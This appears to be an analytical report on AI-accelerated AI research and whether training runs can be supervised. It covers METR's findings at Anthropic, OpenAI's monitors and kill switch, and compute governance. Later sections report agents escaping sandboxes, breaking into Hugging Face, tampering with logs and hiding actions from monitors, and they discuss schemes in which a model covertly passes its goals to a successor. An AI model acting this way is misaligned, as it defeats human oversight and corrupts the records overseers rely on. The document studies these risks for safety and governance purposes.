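Even if the feedback passes the threshold, several shortages could weaken it again. Human labour could run short if AIs lack the judgement to choose research directions. Computing for experiments could run short, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, and so could computing for training runs if new methods work only at large scale. Running the AI researchers also takes chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

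Progress could also stop after a brief spurt if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose that two steps each use half the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing, the run will still need half as much as before.

Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which could relieve some of these shortages. But this takes longer than improving software, and Cunningham and colleagues mostly leave it out of their calculation.

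According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR reported in November 2026 that it had found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. METR had unusually good access, so its finding is evidence against an imminent shortage. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR reached this conclusion or which shortages it examined. Anthropic was also still adding chips, so its experience can't show what would happen with a fixed number of them.

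### Running out of data

An intelligence explosion might also run short of training data. Forethought expects a shortage to slow the explosion but not prevent it. The amount of data is the easiest part of the problem, because better software means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a harder problem. Developers now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate difficult work and by having models rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce its own examples of better work. It could do so by thinking for a long time about each example or by practising on tasks that are easier to check than to solve, both of which take computing.

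The computing needed could be manageable. Suppose an AI has to write a million demonstrations of 100,000 tokens each, and makes 100 attempts at each to get a good one. That comes to 10¹³ tokens, about what Chan and colleagues think OpenAI can produce in a day. Checking the attempts could take much more computing, especially if each one is a plan for an experiment that takes a week.

Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax". Current models work well with the transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Since AI needs many more examples than a person to learn something new, it may be worse at working with its own inventions than with the human ones it started from. Developers could have AI write a lot of varied material on each new method, or find ways for AI to learn from fewer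 examples. Until they did, each invention would make the AI less useful as a researcher.

Forethought mainly argues that these difficulties affect every step about equally. If they make each doubling of software quality take 50% longer, progress still accelerates as long as each doubling takes less time than the one before. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress would then become ten times as fast as today after about 25 months instead of 17. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

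Cunningham and colleagues cite an opposing view from the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Some of those improvements, such as filtering bad text out of pretraining data, may work only once. If so, forecasts based on past software progress would include easy gains that can't be repeated. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that most new methods let models learn more from the same data, which makes a data shortage less likely.

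Forethought concedes that better data may explain a large part of past efficiency gains, so the disagreement is mostly about whether problems with data get worse from one step to the next. They might, because checking an answer gets harder when nobody has yet solved a problem of that kind. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If problems with data made each doubling 32% harder than the last, on top of the usual difficulty, that would cancel the acceleration. A constant 50% penalty would slow progress less in the long run than a smaller penalty that kept growing.

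Learning from less data would also reduce the need for computing. A training run takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a method that needs a tenth as many tokens would need a tenth as much computing for a model of the same size. Forethought expects AI researchers to look for such methods during an explosion, though it is unsure how much better language models have become at learning from less data so far.

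### When one cluster is enough

A cluster that produces a successor by itself has to run the experiments, train the new model and run the AIs that do the research. The time this takes depends on the size of the final training run and the total size of the experiments. A thousand tests at a thousandth of full size add up to one extra full-size run, while a hundred tests at a tenth of full size add up to ten.

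The table shows how long 100,000 H100s would take at 40% of their peak speed if half of them were busy running AI researchers.

| Final run | Experiments equal to one final run | Experiments equal to nine final runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 12 days | 58 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 4 months | 19 months |

A small cluster would be too slow with present methods. Even if it used no chips to run AI researchers, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations and experiments that took nine times as much computing. To finish in a month, it would need methods about a hundred times as efficient. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, that would take about two and a half years, though an AGI might find such methods much sooner. But if the efficiency of small runs improves only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same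 gain would take 11 years at the current pace.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is enough for a new generation every month or two if a run of around 10²⁵ operations can still produce a substantially better model, and if small tests reliably show which improvements will work in a run of that size. The AI must also be able to make its own training data while leaving enough chips for experiments. If the best improvements show up only in tests near full size, or if each successor needs a much larger run than the last, the same cluster will take a year or more per generation unless its owner can add chips.

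## How far AI has sped up its own development

If AI is already helping to build better AI, the companies that use it most should be improving their models faster than before. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies keep their newest models and most of their data private. The closest look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the completion dates of three unreleased models.

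### Two years of progress in one

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, staff and code records, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic held back a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

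METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A steady rise on this index already means exponential improvement. Anthropic has put its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year. On the public version of the index, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. If the same holds here, the earlier trend was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 8 each year, and 1.9 times that pace is equivalent to multiplying it by about 50.

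Using evidence that METR couldn't publish, most of its team also concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up had been 1.3 or 3 times. A doubling was more than many people had expected. thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

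### How firm the number is

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Combining many benchmarks into one scale also requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast.

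One big jump can also look like a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released soon afterwards, scored only about one point above the line. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had made one jump and then returned to its usual pace.

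Anthropic's unreleased models make that less likely, because they continued the faster trend. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The index may also exaggerate how much better the models have become at open-ended work, because it consists mostly of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR also gives reasons the index might be too low. It has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently increased further.

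### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one was probably a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. People could have developed those models without help from AI.

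Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The pace doubled, so if AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2 times the old one. That means AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). This leaves out whatever help Anthropic was already getting from AI before October 2025.

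The effect on software progress may have been larger. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from better software, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general, and that progress from computing continued at the same rate. Software progress then tripled, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the earlier overall rate. If a company could do that while people still directed most of the work, Davidson and Houlden's median guess of an eightfold jump at full automation seems more plausible.

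### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, by clicking an emoji.

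A more careful poll in March asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

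Controlled trials would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. In an early trial, run from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. That result shows little about the far better agents of late 2026. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why the researchers don't trust its results. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these were the people who gained most from it, the trial would understate the benefit. The researchers also couldn't reliably measure how long a task took when a developer had several agents working at once.

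Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

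Kwa (2026) estimated what that much extra code implies for research productivity. Under several standard economic models, coding agents alone would have made researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that the AI doesn't write longer code for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

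Even if people really got 12 times as much work done, AI progress wouldn't be 12 times as fast, because experiments and training runs still take time and chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares three views of how much faster people would have to work to double overall progress. The last two columns below show the progress calculated for larger and smaller gains, assuming that each doubling of working speed multiplies progress by the same factor.

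| Source of the estimate | Speed of work needed to double progress | Progress if people work 4 times as fast | Progress if people work 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | About 8 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Every figure in the last two columns falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the benchmark trend can't show whether staff are working 4 times or 12 times as fast.

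### Who does the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic counts as Claude leading the work.

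Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Companies have no standard method for building such an index, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Even if Claude led every task at level 4, people would still be supervising all of them.

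That makes the trend hard to extrapolate. thezvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But moving from level 4 to 5 may be much harder than moving from level 3 to 4, and Anthropic has not yet recorded a move to level 5.

Claude is already very good at some parts of research. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

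Anthropic has also given Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

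AI models are still weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which knew how each session had ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this is evidence that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

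OpenAI's public claims are harder to compare with these figures. The 100-fold growth in the share of its research computing that runs coding models measures how much its staff use AI, but not how much they gain from it. The company has also said it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. So although OpenAI's president announced the AGI era in September, the company still treats an AI that can do its research as a goal.

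### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

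Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling, according to Brinsa. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

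Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI has sped up its work. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and crossing it would be awkward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but suggests they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

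### Is this just a better tool?

Some experts see AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop. A doubling of the pace of research would be consistent with their view, since good tools have sped up research before. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to help produce the next, so a single speed-up isn't enough.

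Other sceptics think people still do the work that matters most. Anthropic replies that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. But Anthropic concedes that current training methods may never produce good research judgement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

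Peter Bentley objects that an AI must also improve its hardware and test the results in the real world. His objection applies to an AI working alone. At Anthropic, people supply the chips and do much of the testing, so AI can speed up the development cycle without meeting those conditions itself.

### Why there has been no overnight jump

Anthropic's progress has come through a series of trained models, roughly as the retraining argument predicts. This is weak evidence for the argument, because METR's method scores one model after another and would show this pattern in almost any case. If better scaffolding made Claude a better researcher between two training runs, METR's scores would reflect the gain only indirectly, through a next model that was stronger or came sooner.

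A simpler explanation for the absence of a jump is that AI can't yet do all of the research. If people still have to choose directions and check results, their speed will limit progress, even if a training run takes only an afternoon. Both explanations predict what has happened so far, so the record is hardly evidence for one over the other.

People seem to be slowing at least part of the work at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now writes code faster than engineers can review it. If review and planning used to take 40% of a project's time, even instant coding would make the project only two and a half times as fast.

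AI may also take over much of the reviewing and planning. Training runs could then become the slowest part of AI development, which would test the retraining argument. If the argument is right, progress would depend mainly on how long each run takes and how much each new model adds. If not, an AI would keep getting much better at research between large runs.

The argument is less reassuring about the following year. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while still training new models, and without faster growth in training compute. METR found no bottleneck in sight for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

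## Whether the training of a successor can be supervised

If retraining stretches an intelligence explosion over months, people have time to intervene. The fourth premise of the retraining argument is that they can use this time to watch the training runs and stop any that go wrong. To do this, they have to know that a run is happening, judge what it is producing, and be able and willing to stop it. A government may not know that a run exists. A company knows about its own runs, but its staff may misjudge the model they are training or decide that stopping would cost too much.

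### From approval to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company supervises a new model. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally the company releases it to the public. The model must pass a safety review before it moves to each next stage.

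People can first intervene before a training run begins or continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because models become complicated in new ways at each level of ability. It now requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

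During training, OpenAI's model has no live internet access and other AIs monitor it. Classifiers check its internal activity at every token it produces, and automated investigators examine its actions and reasoning when something looks suspicious (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run (Fortune, 2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it covers.

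OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that people or monitors use to stop research jobs that run a model. Each job has an identification number. The software running the model checks that this number is still authorised before producing more output, so revoking the number ends the output within 35 seconds. This works even if the researchers' own code has no way to stop, and the models also stop if the central system breaks down.

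Control Room can halt reinforcement learning because the model has to keep producing attempts to learn from. Pretraining on text doesn't require the model to produce anything, so engineers would have to stop it another way, such as by ending the job on the cluster. A delay in stopping pretraining is less dangerous, since a model that produces no output can't act.

The next review comes before employees start using the model. Once they do, it has access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In this review, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it would behave.

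For an intelligence explosion, this review matters more than the review before public release, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released. But in OpenAI's account, outside testing happens only before public release, and only for the most capable models.

OpenAI's leadership can also overrule safety advice. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. People responsible for the company's commercial success therefore also decide whether to delay its most important product.

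### Two pauses in three months

In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests in closed environments. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated and got onto the internet without permission. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. 日本時事新聞 reports that they also got into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The main model was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so a review before public release would not have covered it.

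The attempt to tamper with the records is a particular problem for the fourth premise, because someone who supervises a run from a screen depends on logs, test scores and transcripts. A model that can change these records can make a bad run look good.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, partly because early evidence suggested that the upcoming Astra model might reach the company's highest category of cyber ability. The tighter security caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security.

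OpenAI also replayed the July activity to see whether its new monitors would have caught it. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is an easier test than a new incident because engineers already know what went wrong.

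In a new incident on 20 September, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after about 12 minutes, and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later, but the run continued for around two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the run should have stopped automatically, and because it didn't, staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to clear an alert or pause the run.

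At 100 tokens a second, an agent can write 900,000 tokens in two and a half hours, but only 3,500 in 35 seconds. Control Room would therefore have greatly reduced how much the agent could write after somebody decided to stop the run. It does not shorten the time before that decision. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, argued that the escape showed that the earlier improvements were insufficient. During the pause, teams of OpenAI's agents attacked its defences and found more flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training.

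In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it relied on, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

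The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop its own training and will sometimes accept the delay. They are weaker evidence that it would stop in time, since agents had already escaped before each pause. The hold on OpenAI's largest run is more encouraging, because it was partly a response to what the next model might be able to do.

### Judging the model during training

The people training a model can see how often it succeeds at its training tasks, and they can infer from a rising success rate that it is learning. To find out what else it has learned, they have to test partly trained versions, and the tests cover only the problems that somebody thought to look for.

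*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited use by employees of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, provided that the first mistakes are small. The failures were found only through real use, which suggests that passing the tests at the end of a training run is not enough.

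Monitors can read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. But Fortune points out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real motives. Recent models are also harder to monitor in general.

These difficulties get worse when an AI does much of the work on its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, considers a company that unknowingly hands its research to a scheming model, which secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Such a model could make the successor share its aims by changing the training data or the way the training program scores answers, and the scores during training might still look completely normal.

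A supervisor would have to check the data, the code and the scoring rules as well as the training run. That is a lot of material, and AI already writes most of the code. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it.

AI monitors can read fast enough, and OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending the company against other models. How much monitors help depends on whether they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10% of problems will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but two copies of one model may both miss the same 10%. This problem would be especially serious if a company used its newest model to monitor that model's successor, because the monitor might share whatever fault it was supposed to find.

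### Seeing a run from outside

A government can detect a large cluster without the owner's help. Each H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the servers and cooling roughly double that. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. The building, the power lines and the cooling equipment are hard to hide, and few companies can afford them.

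Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because governments can count chips and stop particular buyers from getting them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

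Finding a cluster is much easier than determining its use. A data centre used all day to answer customers' questions may look much the same from outside as one used to train a successor, and the same chips can switch between the two tasks. A company could also divide a training run among several sites, though the run would be somewhat slower.

Inspectors would need evidence from inside a country's AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods overlap deliberately, so that a country that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

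Monitoring devices could help in the following way. Suppose a device keeps a sealed record of the work that a cluster does, and the company declares what that work was. Inspectors then choose pieces at random, repeat them on a cluster they trust, and compare the results. If a fraction f of the recorded work differs from the declaration, the chance that n checks will find at least one false piece is

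1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the work is false, 60 checks will detect the deception about 95% of the time. Inspectors would have to repeat only a tiny part of a training run, and they wouldn't need to take the company's secrets off site.

Such a check works only on chips the inspectors know about. It can confirm that a company trained the model it said it would, but not that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues also note that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the necessary devices. If an explosion began in 2027, countries would probably have to rely mostly on the methods that involve people.

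Monitoring training runs would also miss an AI that improved through better scaffolding, more efficient inference or more copies. Monitoring everything a cluster does could reveal some of this, but it would be far more intrusive than counting training runs.

### What the laws require

Two laws already make developers report on large models, and a third soon will. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which borrows heavily from SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in the two state laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

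| Law | Operations used in training | Main duties | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Exempts research and development before a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
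| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Similar to SB 53 |

The timing of the European rule's notice requirement suits the retraining argument. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan large runs in advance, so the Commission could hear about one before it ends. But the duty applies only to companies that put models on the European market, and a model used only to develop its successor might never go on sale.

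California's law deals with internal use more directly, but its summaries are due only every three months. If a company produced a new generation every month, each summary would have to cover three generations. None of the laws requires permission to start a training run.

Companies can meet such requirements without committing to much. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's risk assessments "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. Chan and colleagues find that the mandatory reporting rules either cover AI research inside companies inadequately or don't specify which measurements a company must report. A regulator could receive every document the law requires and still not know how much of the research AI is doing.

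The thresholds become less effective as training a model of a given ability takes less compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ in February 2025, which is below even the European threshold. To keep covering models of the same ability, a threshold would have to fall to a sixth of its value every year.

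Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would not count as frontier models under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But the total under SB 53 includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't get below the threshold simply by calling most of a run post-training.

Lowering the threshold would cover more and more models that are no better than old ones. Regulators could instead look at a company's total stock of chips. Experiments seem to take several times as much computing as the final training run, so even a company that trains small models can need a very large cluster to work out how to train them. Looking at total chips would work until an AI found a method so efficient that it could run both the experiments and the training on a few chips.

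### Whether there is time to review a model

A three-month training run gives people three months to intervene, but for much of that time the model they need to judge doesn't exist yet. The most informative tests have to wait until the run ends, which is also when the company wants to start using the model.

Careful outside review is slow by comparison. METR took 11 weeks to assess research at Anthropic, which probably finished two more models in that time. An outside reviewer who needed that long for each model could not keep up with a company that finished one every month. However, METR was studying the pace of research rather than certifying a particular model, and a narrower review could be much quicker.

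Companies can shorten their reviews, but this may make the reviews worse. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had given safety testers only a few days for evaluations that used to take much longer. AI could speed up some of the work without reducing its quality, for example by running thousands of tests at once. But if a model's failures appear only after it has worked on a problem for a week, a test that finds them will take at least a week.

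Suppose that each successor takes a month to train and is twice as capable as the last. A company that went straight from one run to the next would finish 12 generations in a year and multiply capability by 4,096. If it stopped for two weeks after every run to review the result, each generation would take a month and a half, so it would finish only eight and multiply capability by 256. Its AI would end the year one-sixteenth as capable as that of an equally good rival that skipped the reviews.

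Those figures exaggerate the delay, because a company can test earlier versions during the run and keep only the last checks for the end. But the pressure grows as progress speeds up. At today's pace, a company that pauses for 11 days, like the pause in September, loses 11 days of progress. If progress were ten times as fast, it would lose as much in the same pause as it now makes in 110 days, which could be its entire lead.

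OpenAI's rivals didn't stop when it paused in August. Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that would require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but a company in a race has a strong incentive to believe it. Sam Altman had meanwhile acknowledged that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they behaved in ways the company didn't intend.

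OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, and that the decision should depend on informed democratic choices. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company also wants international standards, partly because countries and companies acting separately may make choices that leave them all worse off. A shared rule would help, because if every company has to stop for two weeks, none falls behind by stopping.

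### Whether an AI would want a successor

Some people think an AI with goals of its own might refuse to train a successor because, like its developers, it would have a training method that couldn't guarantee what goals the successor would have. On this view, an intelligence explosion would pause until people or AIs had learned how to align a successor.

Whether refusing makes sense depends on what the AI expects to happen otherwise. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of achieving its goals by itself. With a successor that shares those goals the chance is 80%, and with one that doesn't it is zero. If q is the probability that the successor will share its goals, training is worthwhile when

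0.8q > 0.1

So the AI should go ahead if q is above 12.5%. If the company will replace it within months anyway, its chance of succeeding alone might be only 1%, so a q of 1.3% would be enough. An AI in a commercial race therefore has little to gain by not going ahead.

The AI might not have to accept much risk either. If it improved itself through many small rounds of post-training, it could check after each one whether its goals had changed. It could also leave its weights unchanged and rely on better scaffolding and more copies, which would probably not affect its goals. This caution would make the explosion harder to detect, because the AI would choose improvements that monitoring of large training runs would miss.

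The argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals and would act on them when asked to do research. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, so general reluctance has evidently not stopped current models from helping to build better ones. They may not have such goals, or may not connect the work with their own replacement.

An AI's reluctance to train its successor is a poor substitute for human supervision. If a more capable model did refuse, its developer could use another model or train the reluctance away. A refusal would at least warn people that the model had preferences about its successor. It would be more dangerous if the model agreed to help and then secretly tried to pass on its goals, as in the scenario from *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

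### Proposals for pacing automated research

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, propose that governments prepare ways to pace AI research before an intelligence explosion begins, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow once one had started. They set out several rules for policymakers to consider, without recommending any one in particular.

Governments would first need better information. They could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly efficiency is improving, and how much training runs and experiments are slowing progress. Companies could also be required to explain how they decide to give an AI more responsibility inside the company, and to report any incidents. These reports, which would go to governments and outside auditors, would fill much of the gap in present laws, and could also include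 generation times.

Reports still depend on the company that writes them, so Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators test models before companies use them internally, or that auditors or supervisors work inside some of the companies. The United States already places resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. An inspector who was present every day could shorten each outside review by weeks, because they would already know how the company worked.

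The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose AIs are at the frontier of AI research or pass some threshold of research ability. These requirements would still cover a model that became a much better researcher through efficient training or post-training, which a rule based on counting operations could miss. But the tests would matter more, because research ability is harder to measure than the number of operations.

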